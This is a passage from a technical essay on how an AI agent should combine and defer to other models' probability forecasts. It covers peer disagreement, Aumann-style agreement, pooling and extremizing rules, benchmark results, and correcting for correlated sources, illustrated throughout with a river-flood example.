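where E is the receiver's own estimate. It is also equivalent to expecting the source to be at least as accurate as oneself on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

Testing the condition only on the probabilities of claims isn't enough. In a counterexample with three possibilities, the receiver trusts the source about every claim, even conditionally on other claims. But whatever its probabilities turned out to be, the source would recommend a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which possibility is true, and the receiver expects to lose 0.26 on that bet.

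Most deference is local. We trust a weather forecaster about rain, for example, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. For a single yes-or-no question, we can test the flood model's raw forecasts by comparing the expected losses with and without them. Suppose the barriers that prevent $100,000 of flood damage now cost $45,000 to put up. A receiver that knows only the 20% base rate leaves the barriers in storage and expects to lose $20,000 a week. If it acts on the raw forecasts, it puts up the barriers in the quarter of weeks with a "50%" forecast, and its expected loss rises to $21,250. The model fails the test at this price, but it would be useful if the barriers cost $30,000.

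An underconfident source can pass this test. Suppose floods followed 60% of its "50%" forecasts and 5% of its "10%" forecasts. A receiver that knows only the base rate would do at least as well letting the source make every decision about the river as it would deciding for itself, and better still by correcting the forecasts. The test is most useful when the receiver can't correct them, for instance when it hands a task to a sub-agent that will act on its own probabilities.

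### Two equals with the same evidence

Philosophers have argued a good deal about what epistemic peers should do when they disagree. Two parties are epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example by David Christensen, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have often done with equal success. One gets $43 and the other $45.

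On the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, the friend who got $43 should now think $45 just as likely. The argument is that before the meal, she thought each of them would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed, and she can't tell from his answer which of them was wrong without relying on the calculation in dispute. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent and almost never match, Bayes' rule gives each answer a probability of 47%, with about 5% left for both being wrong.

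Elga added that if she sided with herself every time, she would eventually conclude that she was the better calculator without having checked any of the bills. This is the same mistake as scoring a source by its agreement with the receiver.

The main objection to splitting the difference, which Thomas Kelly pressed, is that the result may not depend on what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One peer reads it correctly, and the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%. With the same two estimates, they would also have ended at 50% if the evidence had supported 80%.

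Defenders of the steadfast view take this to show that the peer who read the evidence correctly should not change her probability, because the other peer's misreading doesn't change what the evidence supports. Some defenders instead argue that the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable probability, so peers can disagree without either having made a mistake. The view is most convincing when a mistake is very unlikely. For example, an agent whose proof has passed a proof checker such as Lean should barely lower its confidence when another model outputs "false". But a bad calculation usually looks fine to the person who made it, so the friend with the wrong total would also think she was entitled to keep her answer.

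Under Kelly's own proposal, the total-evidence view, an agent should weigh both the original evidence and each party's judgment of it. One dissenting friend might matter little against a careful calculation, but twenty who had worked separately and all got $45 would outweigh it. This seems right, but it doesn't much help the receiver decide how far to revise its answer. An agent that has misjudged the evidence will probably also misjudge how strong it is, and so give its own answer too much weight.

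Much of this dispute depends on whether the agent receiving the prediction can make mistakes. An agent that reasoned perfectly would learn nothing from a peer with the same evidence, because given that evidence, the peer's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. Such an agent should keep its own answer, as the steadfast view holds. Any real model makes mistakes, so it should treat its own answer as one more report from a fallible source with a track record. It may still favour that answer if it has a separate reason to, such as having run a check that the other model did not.

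### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when a source is clearly superior, that authority's belief should replace the receiver's own reasons on the question, instead of being weighed with them.

The best argument for deferring to a source is its track record. Suppose a source is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the receiver is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the source is right 89% of the time. A receiver that always follows the source gets 95% of the answers right. Siding with itself in ordinary disagreements would lower that score, and weighing both answers would still lead it to choose the source's answer every time.

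Weighing the other model's prediction alongside its own reasons would change the receiver's confidence, though. The receiver should be 98% confident when the two agree and 89% confident when they disagree, but if it replaces its own reasons with the prediction, it will be 95% confident in both cases. An agent that asks a person to confirm anything below 90% would then skip the check when the two disagree, which is when the check is needed.

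Replacement also fails when the receiver's reasons are unusually good. If the receiver has run a test that is right 99% of the time, the source is right in only 16% of the cases where it disagrees with the result. Critics describe more extreme cases, such as a medical model that recommends a hundred times the normal dose. A receiver that has set all its own reasons aside has no grounds for refusing. A defender can reply that the absurd dose is a reason to doubt that the model is an authority on this question. I think this reply gives up much of the original view, because the receiver is again using its own knowledge of medicine, this time to decide whether to trust the model.

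In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, Ward (2016) distinguishes strong and weak conceptions of epistemic authority. He criticises Zagzebski's defence of a strong conception and argues that only the weak one suits courts, or any other setting where people can publicly justify relying on experts. Many AI systems are used in such settings. A hospital, for example, would struggle to defend a treatment by saying that its agent had relied on another model's prediction instead of the patient's test results.

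### Three disagreements between models

**A stronger model with the same inputs.** Suppose a small model and a much larger one look at the same satellite image and disagree about whether the river has burst its banks. They aren't peers, so the equal-weight view doesn't apply, and the small model should normally adopt the larger one's answer. How confident it should then be depends on how their errors are related. In the 95% and 70% example, suppose instead that the large model is right whenever the small one is. The large model is then right every time they disagree, and 93% of the time when they agree. Disagreement would therefore make the large model's answer more credible, whereas it made the answer less credible when the errors were independent.

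If the receiver is a language model and answers the same prompt twice, the two answers come from equally reliable sources by construction. It has no reason to prefer the first answer, so the steadfast view has little support here.

Agreement between samples from the same model can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that on 80% of yes-or-no questions the model gives the right answer in 95% of its samples, and that on the other 20% it gives the wrong answer in 95% of them. A single answer is right 77% of the time. If a second sample agrees, the probability rises only to 80%, and it stays there however many more samples agree, because the receiver still can't tell which kind of question it is facing. Agreement from an independent source with the same accuracy would have raised it to 92%. If the second sample disagrees, the probability falls to 50%. Asking a copy of oneself is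 therefore a reasonable way to find unstable answers, but it does little to confirm stable ones. *TRACE* (2026) likewise treats agents built from one base model as strongly correlated and their consensus as weak evidence.

**A different model with private data.** The receiver has its soil readings and a probability of 30%, while the corrected flood model has other data and a probability of 40%. The receiver would end up at 30% if it kept its own probability, 35% if it split the difference, and 40% if it deferred. If the two sets of data are conditionally independent, the correct answer is 53%, so all three results are too low, as is the result of any other rule that stays between 30% and 40%.

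### Why Bayesians with one prior can't agree to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have different private data. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

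To prove this, call the two people Carol and Dan, and let *M* be the set of all situations consistent with their common knowledge. *M* divides into separate pieces, one for each thing Carol might have learned. Since her probability is common knowledge, it is the same number, *q*₁, in every piece, so the prior probability of the event given *M* is also *q*₁. The same reasoning for Dan shows that this probability is *q*₂, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

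The theorem requires more than each person knowing the other's probability, as a version of Aumann's own counterexample shows. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Carol and Dan each work out the probability that it is 1 or 4. Carol learns only whether the number is at most 2, and Dan learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1, so Carol's probability is 1/2 and Dan's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but they still differ. Dan can't rule out that the number is 3, in which case Carol wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

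They can fix this by talking to each other. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied a process in which two people take turns announcing their probabilities and update after each announcement. Carol says 1/2, and Dan learns nothing from this because she would have said it whatever she had learned. Dan says 1/3, so Carol now knows that the number isn't 4. She would now say 0 if she had learned that the number was 3 or 4, but she says 1/2 again, so Dan learns that it is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 himself.

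Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that this process always ends in agreement if the two share a prior and there are finitely many things each could have learned. But for any number of steps, they could construct a case in which each person repeats a probability that differs from the other's until the last step, when they agree. Polemarchakis (2016), in *Rational Dialogs*, concluded that eventual consensus is the only property all such conversations have. An observer therefore can't conclude that two agents are ignoring each other just because their probabilities haven't changed for several rounds.

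Aumann's premises are demanding for both people and models. Both parties must be honest, believe each other, calculate perfectly and understand what the other might have observed. In Aumann's example, two people toss the same coin of unknown bias. A probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss could come from one earlier toss that landed heads, or from four tosses with three heads. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the speaker saw can't tell how much evidence the probability reflects, though further exchanges can reveal this.

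The common prior is probably the hardest premise to defend for models that learned from different data. Aaronson discusses a parallel problem for people in *The Complexity of Agreement*. If your prior differs from someone else's because of your upbringing or genes, it isn't clear why you should favour your own. This question seems to apply even more strongly to two models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Copies of one model come closer to a common prior, but *TRACE* describes even them as only approximating it, and calls the use of Aumann's theorem for debates between language models an assumption.

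### Agreeing without pooling what they know

Two agents can also agree before they have combined their information. Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and Carol sees one while Dan sees the other. Asked for the probability that the coins match, both say 50%, because the coin each hasn't seen is equally likely to match or not. They agree at once, their probabilities are common knowledge, and exchanging probabilities again won't change them. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known for certain whether the coins matched. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with bits in place of coins.

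Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had already shown that the parties can agree on a different belief from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence directly. They also showed that such cases have probability zero, and the coin example helps explain why. Suppose that Dan's coin lands heads 51% of the time. Carol now says 51% if she saw heads and 49% if she saw tails, so Dan can infer what she saw and immediately knows the answer. But if Carol rounds to the nearest 10%, she says 50% in both cases, and Dan can't tell what she saw. Language models often give round numbers, so such failures may be much more common among them than the theorem implies.

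Two models that both output 50% may have nothing useful to add to each other, or they may have evidence that would settle the question if combined. An agent can't tell which from the probabilities alone, so it should ask for the models' evidence when the stakes justify it.

### How long agreement takes

Aaronson proved that two Bayesians with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. The bound doesn't depend on how much either of them knows, and it still holds if each message is only two bits long. He had expected to find that honest people can disagree because settling a question would take an absurdly long conversation.

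With ε and δ both at 0.1, the expression is still 1,000, before any constant factor. Computation is a worse obstacle. Aaronson gives a procedure that would let agents with limited computing power imitate the conversation, but he calls it "still not practical". Its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion for the same values.

In one of his examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a probability of 5%, and Alice gives them 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate after her reply to be 90% on average, though it could land on either side. In an ordinary conversation, she might hope to move him only to 10% or 15%. Two agents who reliably move a little way towards each other each round aren't doing what the theorem describes.

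### Agreement protocols without a shared prior

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) keep Aaronson's bound without assuming that the two parties share a prior or calculate perfectly. Each day in their setting, a person and a model see different data about a new case, take turns sharing forecasts until the forecasts are close, and then learn the outcome. The same method works for two models.

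Instead of Bayesian rationality, they require what they call conversation calibration. On the days when one party forecast a 60% chance of a flood and the other replied with 40%, floods should have followed 40% of the time. The same must hold for every pair of consecutive forecasts in each round. This requirement is much weaker than being right given everything said so far, and an agent can check it against past conversations.

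It is enough to force agreement. Let *h* be one party's forecast, *m* the other's reply and *y* the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If *m* is calibrated in this way, then on average

(*h* − *y*)² − (*m* − *y*)² = (*h* − *m*)².

So whenever the reply differs from the previous forecast by more than ε, the average squared error falls by more than ε². If the parties still disagree on a share δ of days after *K* rounds, the error has fallen by at least *K*δε². Since the error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, *K* can be at most 1/(δε²). By the same argument, the conversation makes the forecasts more accurate, and longer conversations improve them more.

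The paper gives an efficient method for making any forecasting model approximately meet the condition. If the parties only need to agree on what to do, they can exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, and the bound improves to 1/(εδ) rounds. These results require a long series of cases with known outcomes, so an agent can't use them for a single conversation with an unfamiliar model.

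These protocols can still stop at the two-coin answer, so *Collaborative Prediction* adds a condition under which agreement does combine the parties' information. Roughly, whenever their joint data can improve on a constant forecast, at least one party's data must improve on it slightly by itself. The two-coin example fails this condition because seeing only one coin doesn't help predict whether they match. The wet soil and the flood model's data meet it because each is informative by itself.

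Agents also need to know when to stop communicating. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) notes that agents can agree and then disagree again, so it defines lasting agreement as a state in which more rounds could never change which action they report as best.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested conversation calibration on language models. Two agents each saw a map of the same small maze with half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed every cell. The agents exchanged up to four rounds of messages before each move. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, sending stated probabilities worked no better than sending only a proposed move. The researchers then trained a small network to correct each forecast using that forecast and the one before it. After four rounds, the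 corrected probabilities at least doubled the average share of mazes solved for every model.

Some of that gain came from the fact that the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule, so it had probably also learned something about how to interpret the model's numbers.

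Giving each agent the other's full response, including its reasoning where available, didn't help either. The two models tested this way solved almost no mazes. But GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% by itself when it had the complete map, so for that model, pooling the raw data worked far better than any exchange of opinions.

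## Formulas for combining probabilities

A receiver often has several forecasts for one claim and knows little about how their sources produced them. A pooling rule is a formula for combining these probabilities into one, so the receiver doesn't have to specify a likelihood for every combination of reports. To compare the three best-known rules, suppose one model puts the probability of a flood next week at 80% and another puts it at 60%.

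The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂.

With equal weights it gives 70%. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead, which is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds:

log-odds = *w*₁ × log-odds₁ + *w*₂ × log-odds₂.

The two forecasts are odds of 4 and 1.5. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(4 × 1.5), or 2.45, which is a probability of about 71%. The multiplicative rule, which Easwaran and colleagues call Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), has no weights in its basic form:

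odds = odds₁ × odds₂.

It gives odds of 6, or about 86%.

The linear and logarithmic pools always give a probability between the two forecasts, while the multiplicative rule can give one higher than both. The multiplicative result is correct when each forecast reflects separate evidence, as it did for the receiver with the wet soil. If a model's forecast rose from 50% to 60%, its evidence favours a flood by a factor of 1.5, which should make even a receiver at 80% more confident.

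### Solving the flood example

The multiplicative rule assumes that everyone started from 50%. With any other base rate, the receiver has to divide by the base-rate odds, as it did when it combined the flood model's forecast with its soil readings:

odds = (odds₁ × odds₂) / base-rate odds.

With *n* sources, the formula divides *n* − 1 times. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) cites a 1982 paper by Bordley for it.

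We can now answer the question about the river, where the base rate is 20% and two models each forecast 50%. Suppose both are calibrated and their evidence is conditionally independent. Each forecast is odds of 1 and the base rate is odds of 0.25, so the combined odds are (1 × 1)/0.25 = 4, a probability of 80%. Each model found evidence that quadrupled the odds, and the receiver should count both pieces. (The 64% in an earlier section was lower because floods followed only 40% of those models' "50%" forecasts.)

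If the two models used identical evidence in the same way, the second forecast adds nothing and the answer is 50%. Partial overlap usually gives an answer in between. The answer is 20%, the base rate, if developers trained both models on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as they sometimes do. Such models start from 50%, so their forecasts of 50% mean that they found no evidence either way, and the receiver should stay at the base rate.

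Each rule is the Bayesian answer under a particular assumption about the sources:

| Rule | 80% and 60%, base rate 50% | 50% and 50%, base rate 20% | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 70% | 50% | One source has the right probability and the receiver can't tell which |
| Logarithmic pool | 71% | 50% | The sources share nearly all their evidence and errors |
| Multiplicative rule | 86% | 50% | Their evidence is separate and the base rate is 50% |
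| Multiplicative rule with base-rate correction | 86% | 80% | Their evidence is separate |

Kahn's model handles cases between these assumptions. For two slightly overconfident experts who say 70% and 80%, it gives 76% if their forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 given the outcome, and 88% if the correlation is zero. Kahn also simulated groups of up to ten experts. The corrected multiplicative rule matched the full model when the experts were independent, but its scores fell steeply as correlation and the number of experts grew. At a correlation of 0.5, a plain average did about as well as the full model. Multiplying is therefore riskier than averaging for an agent that doesn't know how correlated its sources' forecasts are.

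### Properties that conflict

Statisticians have also compared pooling rules by which desirable properties they have. One such property is unanimity, which requires that if every source gives the same probability, the pool gives it too. The linear and logarithmic pools have this property, unlike the multiplicative rule. In the flood example, however, requiring unanimity rules out the correct answer of 80%.

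A rule should also give the same result whether the receiver pools the forecasts and then updates on new evidence that everyone sees, or lets each source update first and then pools. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. Suppose two models say 90% and 10%, and then a gauge reading arrives with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the receiver averages first, it gets 50%, and the reading raises this to 90%. If the models update first, they move to 98.8% and 50%, and the average is only 74%. The logarithmic pool gives 90% in either order. The multiplicative rule gives 90% if the receiver pools first, but 98.8% if the models update first, because it then counts the reading twice. The base-rate correction fixes this if the receiver updates the base rate on the reading as well.

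The linear pool does better than the logarithmic pool when the same question can be asked in more or less detail. Suppose one model gives 50% to no flood, 40% to a minor flood and 10% to a major one, while another gives 50%, 10% and 40%. Both put the chance of some flood at 50%, and so does the linear pool, whether the receiver adds up the two kinds of flood before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool gives 50% if the receiver adds them up before pooling and 44% if it adds them up afterwards, so the receiver's forecast of a flood would depend on whether a developer had happened to list minor and major floods separately.

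For questions with three or more possible answers, no rule has all these properties unless it uses only one source. McConway proved in 1981 that, for such questions, only the linear pool both keeps unanimous opinions and gives the same result at every level of detail. But the linear pool fails the test with the gauge reading unless one source has all the weight. The conflict disappears for a yes-or-no question because there is no coarser question. The logarithmic pool then passes both remaining tests, although it can still give the wrong answer, as it does for the river.

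### Why an average of good forecasts is underconfident

Averaging has a good reputation partly because it works well on problems that differ from forecasting. Wang and colleagues describe how Francis Galton found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. Each guess was the true weight plus an error, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Two good forecasters, however, may disagree because each has evidence the other lacks, and averaging their probabilities then gives too little weight to each one's evidence.

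Suppose two calibrated models each give an event a probability of 50% in a fifth of weeks and 12.5% in the rest, which averages to the base rate of 20%. Suppose also that their evidence is independent conditional on whether the event occurs.

- When both say 50%, the average is 50%, but floods follow 80% of the time.
- When they disagree, the average is 31%, but floods follow 36% of the time.
- When both say 12.5%, the average is 12.5%, but floods follow only 7.5% of the time.

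The average is too close to the base rate in all three cases. It still has a better Brier score (0.128) than either model (0.138), but the corrected multiplicative rule has an even better one (0.120).

This is a general problem. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, credit Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with showing why a linear pool can need recalibration even if every forecast in it is calibrated. A short proof uses the fact that a calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome *y* equals its own variance. If *m* is the average of two calibrated forecasts, then

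cov(*m*, *y*) = ½[var(*p*₁) + var(*p*₂)],

var(*m*) = ½[var(*p*₁) + var(*p*₂)] − ¼var(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

The variance is smaller than the covariance unless the two forecasts always agree. The average therefore moves too little, so when it rises by one point, the frequency of floods tends to rise by more than one point.

Averaging is nevertheless safer than picking a source at random. The squared error of the average of two forecasts is lower than the mean of their squared errors by a quarter of the squared gap between them. For forecasts of 80% and 60%, the difference is 0.01, whether or not the river floods. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of argument to justify running one forecasting system several times and averaging the results.

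### Extremizing

Extremizing corrects an underconfident pool by pushing its probability away from 50%. The usual formula multiplies the average log-odds of *n* sources by a factor *d* greater than 1:

log-odds = *d* × (log-odds₁ + … + log-oddsₙ)/*n*.

With two sources, *d* = 1 gives the logarithmic pool and *d* = 2 gives the multiplicative rule. Choosing a larger *d* means treating more of the sources' evidence as separate. With *d* = √3, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed, forecasts of 80% and 60% combine to 83%.

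Peng and colleagues summarise two reasons for extremizing, both from a 2014 paper by Baron and others. One is that forecasters have partly independent information. The other is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A forecaster who ought to say 95% can be too low by up to 95 points but too high by only five, so random errors pull the average towards the middle of the scale.

The usual formula can make the combined forecast less accurate when the base rate is far from 50%. It leaves two forecasts of 50% unchanged for any *d*, and with *d* = √3 it lowers two forecasts of 30% to 19%. But if the base rate is 20%, a forecast of 30% is evidence for a flood, and two such forecasts based on separate evidence should combine to 42%. A receiver that knows the base rate should instead move the average forecast away from the base rate, by multiplying the difference between their log-odds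 by *d*. With *d* = 2 and a base rate of 20%, two forecasts of 50% for the river combine to 80%.

Alur and colleagues tested extremizing on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about real events. Their system uses language-model agents that search for news before forecasting. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. Extremizing the average log-odds by a factor of √3 lowered the score to 0.1085. Platt scaling, which here multiplied the log-odds of the plain mean by the same factor, reached 0.1076. The ten runs came from one system, so they can't have had ten separate bodies of evidence. The researchers found that language models' forecasts are biased towards 50%, and much of the gain probably came from correcting this bias.

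The researchers also tried using a language model to combine the forecasts. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, and the researchers noticed that such supervisors gave outliers too much weight. Another version, which could run searches to settle disagreements and replaced the mean only when its confidence in the change was high, scored 0.1125.

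### When the receiver knows only the forecasts

Arieli and colleagues ask what a receiver can guarantee if it consults two experts once and knows neither the base rate nor what evidence they have. They compare the receiver's probability with that of someone who has all the experts' evidence and knows how it arose. A combination rule's regret is the worst-case expected squared difference between these two probabilities.

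Without any assumptions, the receiver can't do better than to ignore the experts and always predict 50%, which has a regret of 0.25. This follows from the two-coin problem in the last section, where both parties predict 50% even though their combined evidence determines the answer.

Some knowledge of the situation helps a great deal. Suppose one expert knows everything the other knows, but the receiver can't tell which expert that is. The plain average then has a regret of 0.0625. Its worst case pairs an expert who has no evidence and says 50% with one who knows the answer, so the average is off by 25 points. Arieli and colleagues cut the regret to 0.0225, the lowest possible, by weighting each forecast in proportion to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which favours forecasts near 0 or 1. (They use the square root of this weight when the forecasts are more than 40 points apart.)

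For experts with conditionally independent evidence, they use the corrected multiplicative rule and guess that the base rate is the average of the two forecasts, which gives a regret of 0.0260. For forecasts of 80% and 60%, the guessed base rate is 70% and the combined forecast is 72%. The weighted average from the previous case also gives 72%, and the two formulas are algebraically identical for any forecasts within 40 points of each other. For such forecasts, the receiver can use the same formula without knowing which of the two situations it is in.

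The flood example is close to the hardest case for independent evidence. To prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225, Arieli and colleagues let the base rate be either 19% or 81% and have both experts forecast 50%. The correct answer is 81% in the first case and 19% in the second, so a receiver that doesn't know the base rate has no better answer than 50%. As the number of independent experts grows, the lowest regret that a rule can guarantee rises towards 0.25, even though a receiver that knew the base rate could combine all their forecasts exactly.

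Looking up the base rate may therefore help an agent more than using a more sophisticated formula. If the agent has a long list of a calibrated source's past forecasts, it can estimate the base rate by averaging them, even without knowing the outcomes.

### Combining language models' forecasts with each other

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models, without web search, to forecast questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the plain average of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. These models were overconfident, unlike those of Alur and colleagues, so extremizing their average would probably have made it worse.

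Douven then trained a logistic regression on 160 earlier questions to weight the models. The regression scored 0.241, better than any single model. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, and its largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from the others'. The weights had almost no relation to accuracy. That fits the theory, but an improvement of 0.009 over always predicting 50% is small for 94 questions. The regression beat the plain average on only 46 of them, so its lead came from large improvements on fewer than half the questions.

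Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models combined can match a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, learned weights on half the questions in each group and tested them on the other half. At least one pair of weaker models did as well as the strongest model or better in 11 groups with learned weights, and in eight with equal weights. But the researchers identified the successful pairs from the test scores, which an agent couldn't do in advance. Across all 1,121 weaker pairs, 28% matched the strongest model with learned weights and 6% with equal weights. These rates are a better guide to what an agent could expect from a pair chosen at random.

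### Adding a model to a market or a crowd

A less accurate source can still improve a more accurate one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when. Let *g* be the forecast the receiver already has, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome. Moving a share λ of the way from *g* to *f* changes the average squared error by

2λE[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*)] + λ²E[(*f* − *g*)²].

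A positive weight can help only if the first expectation is negative, meaning the model tends to disagree with *g* in the direction of the truth. The best λ is minus the first expectation divided by the second. A model less accurate than *g* should therefore get less than half the weight, and a model whose disagreements are unrelated to *g*'s errors should get none.

Three groups have tested such combinations on real forecasts. Alur and colleagues blended their system's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology. Tiwari and colleagues used 4,974 questions with existing forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models, and added forecasts from four open models that couldn't search the web. For each forecast, the researchers learned the weights only from questions already settled by then. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four newer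 models the same saved search results for 144 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi.

| Combination | Best single source | Combined | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues: system and market, fitted weights | 0.111 (market) | 0.106 | −4% |
| Tiwari and colleagues: four models and existing forecast, learned weights | 0.0757 (existing forecast, recalibrated) | 0.0732 | −3% |
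| Tao and colleagues: plain average of four models | 0.217 (best model) | 0.219 | +1% |
| Tao and colleagues: half models, half market | 0.176 (market) | 0.189 | +7% |
| Tao and colleagues: one-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.176 (market) | 0.179 | +2% |

Alur and colleagues fitted a blend that gave their system a third of the weight. The ForecastGym scores in the table imply that the best weight for the models was zero or slightly negative, so on those questions the receiver would have done best to use the market price alone.

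The two results are compatible if a model's value depends on how much information the market price already reflects. Tiwari and colleagues found that the models' total weight was 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In ForecastGym, where the models fell far behind the market, the researchers attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Alur and colleagues' agents could choose their own searches and follow them up, which may be why they still added information to the market price.

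None of these gains is large, and the one Tiwari and colleagues measured still needs confirmation. On a later set of 1,173 questions, they found an improvement of 0.0023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049. They also compared models that had seen the existing forecast before answering with models that hadn't. Seeing it cut the potential gain from combining the model's forecast with the existing one by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An agent that wants to pool another model's forecast should therefore ask for it before revealing the forecasts it already has.

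## Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose ten web pages each put the chance of a flood next week at 50%, when the base rate is 20%. If the ten forecasts came from separate evidence, each would quadruple the odds, and the corrected multiplicative rule would give a probability of 99.9996%. If nine of the pages copied the tenth, the correct answer is 50%. A receiver that multiplies anyway is double counting, which means treating reports that share evidence or errors as if each were separate evidence.

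### Why sources depend on each other

Copying is the most obvious cause of double counting, and it includes summaries and translations of a forecast as well as exact repeats. Two models can also make separate calculations from the same data. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) gives the example of two weather forecasters who use the same instrument. Its model has a fixed set of conditionally independent signals, and each expert sees only some of them.

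For the river, suppose there are three signs of a coming flood, and each doubles the odds. One model sees the first and second signs, and another sees the second and third. Each multiplies the base-rate odds of 0.25 by four and forecasts 50%. All three signs together give odds of 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%. This lies between the 50% for identical evidence and the 80% for separate evidence. A receiver that knows what the models share can get there directly:

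combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂) / odds given only the shared evidence.

The shared sign alone gives odds of 0.5, so the combined odds are (1 × 1)/0.5 = 2. If the models share no evidence, the denominator is the base-rate odds and the formula becomes the corrected multiplicative rule.

Shared training is harder to see. Two flood models trained on records from the same wet decade may both overestimate the effect of heavy rain, even if they now use data from different gauges. Finally, an agent's own output can come back to it. The agent publishes a forecast, a second agent uses it, and the first agent later treats the second's forecast as confirmation.

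Wang and colleagues note that forecasters usually work from overlapping data with similar methods, so their errors rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth and cancel out.

Sources can also become dependent by talking to each other, as *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) describes. Suppose three forecasters each measure a river's height independently. One of them, the middle forecaster, talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other. Each then reports the average of the measurements they know. A plain average of the three reports gives the middle forecaster's measurement 44% of the weight instead of a third, which raises the expected squared error by only about 6%. The effect on the receiver's confidence is much larger. If the receiver knows how precise each report is and assumes the reports are independent, it will count 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 measurements when there were only three.

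### The effective number of sources

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of sources.

The simplest case has *m* sources. Each has an error variance of *v*, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is *mv* from the individual sources plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* from the pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives

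variance of the average = *v* × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*.

The average of *n* independent sources would have a variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent sources. As *m* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such sources is worth more than two independent ones. This limit exists because averaging shrinks the part of the error unique to each source but not the part they all share. Clemen and Winkler described the resulting upper bounds as "remarkably low".

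| Error correlation | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation in the formula is between the sources' errors, not between their forecasts.

Kahn found the same limit for probabilities expressed as log-odds. Suppose the base rate of flooding is 20%, and ten calibrated flood models all forecast 50%, with an error correlation of 0.5. One such forecast multiplies the base-rate odds by 4. The ten are equivalent to 1.82 independent models, so together they multiply the odds by 4 to the power of 1.82, or about 12, which makes the probability of a flood 76%. As more models are added, the probability approaches 80%, the same as for two independent models.

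Researchers now use the formula for panels of language models that grade other models' answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), for example, estimates that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. But the effective number can be misleading for a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, and any two are wrong together 8% of the time. Their error correlation is 0.25, so they are worth two independent judges. If all three are wrong whenever two are, the majority is wrong 8% of the time. If all three are never wrong together, each pair's joint errors fall on different cases, so the majority is wrong 24% of the time.

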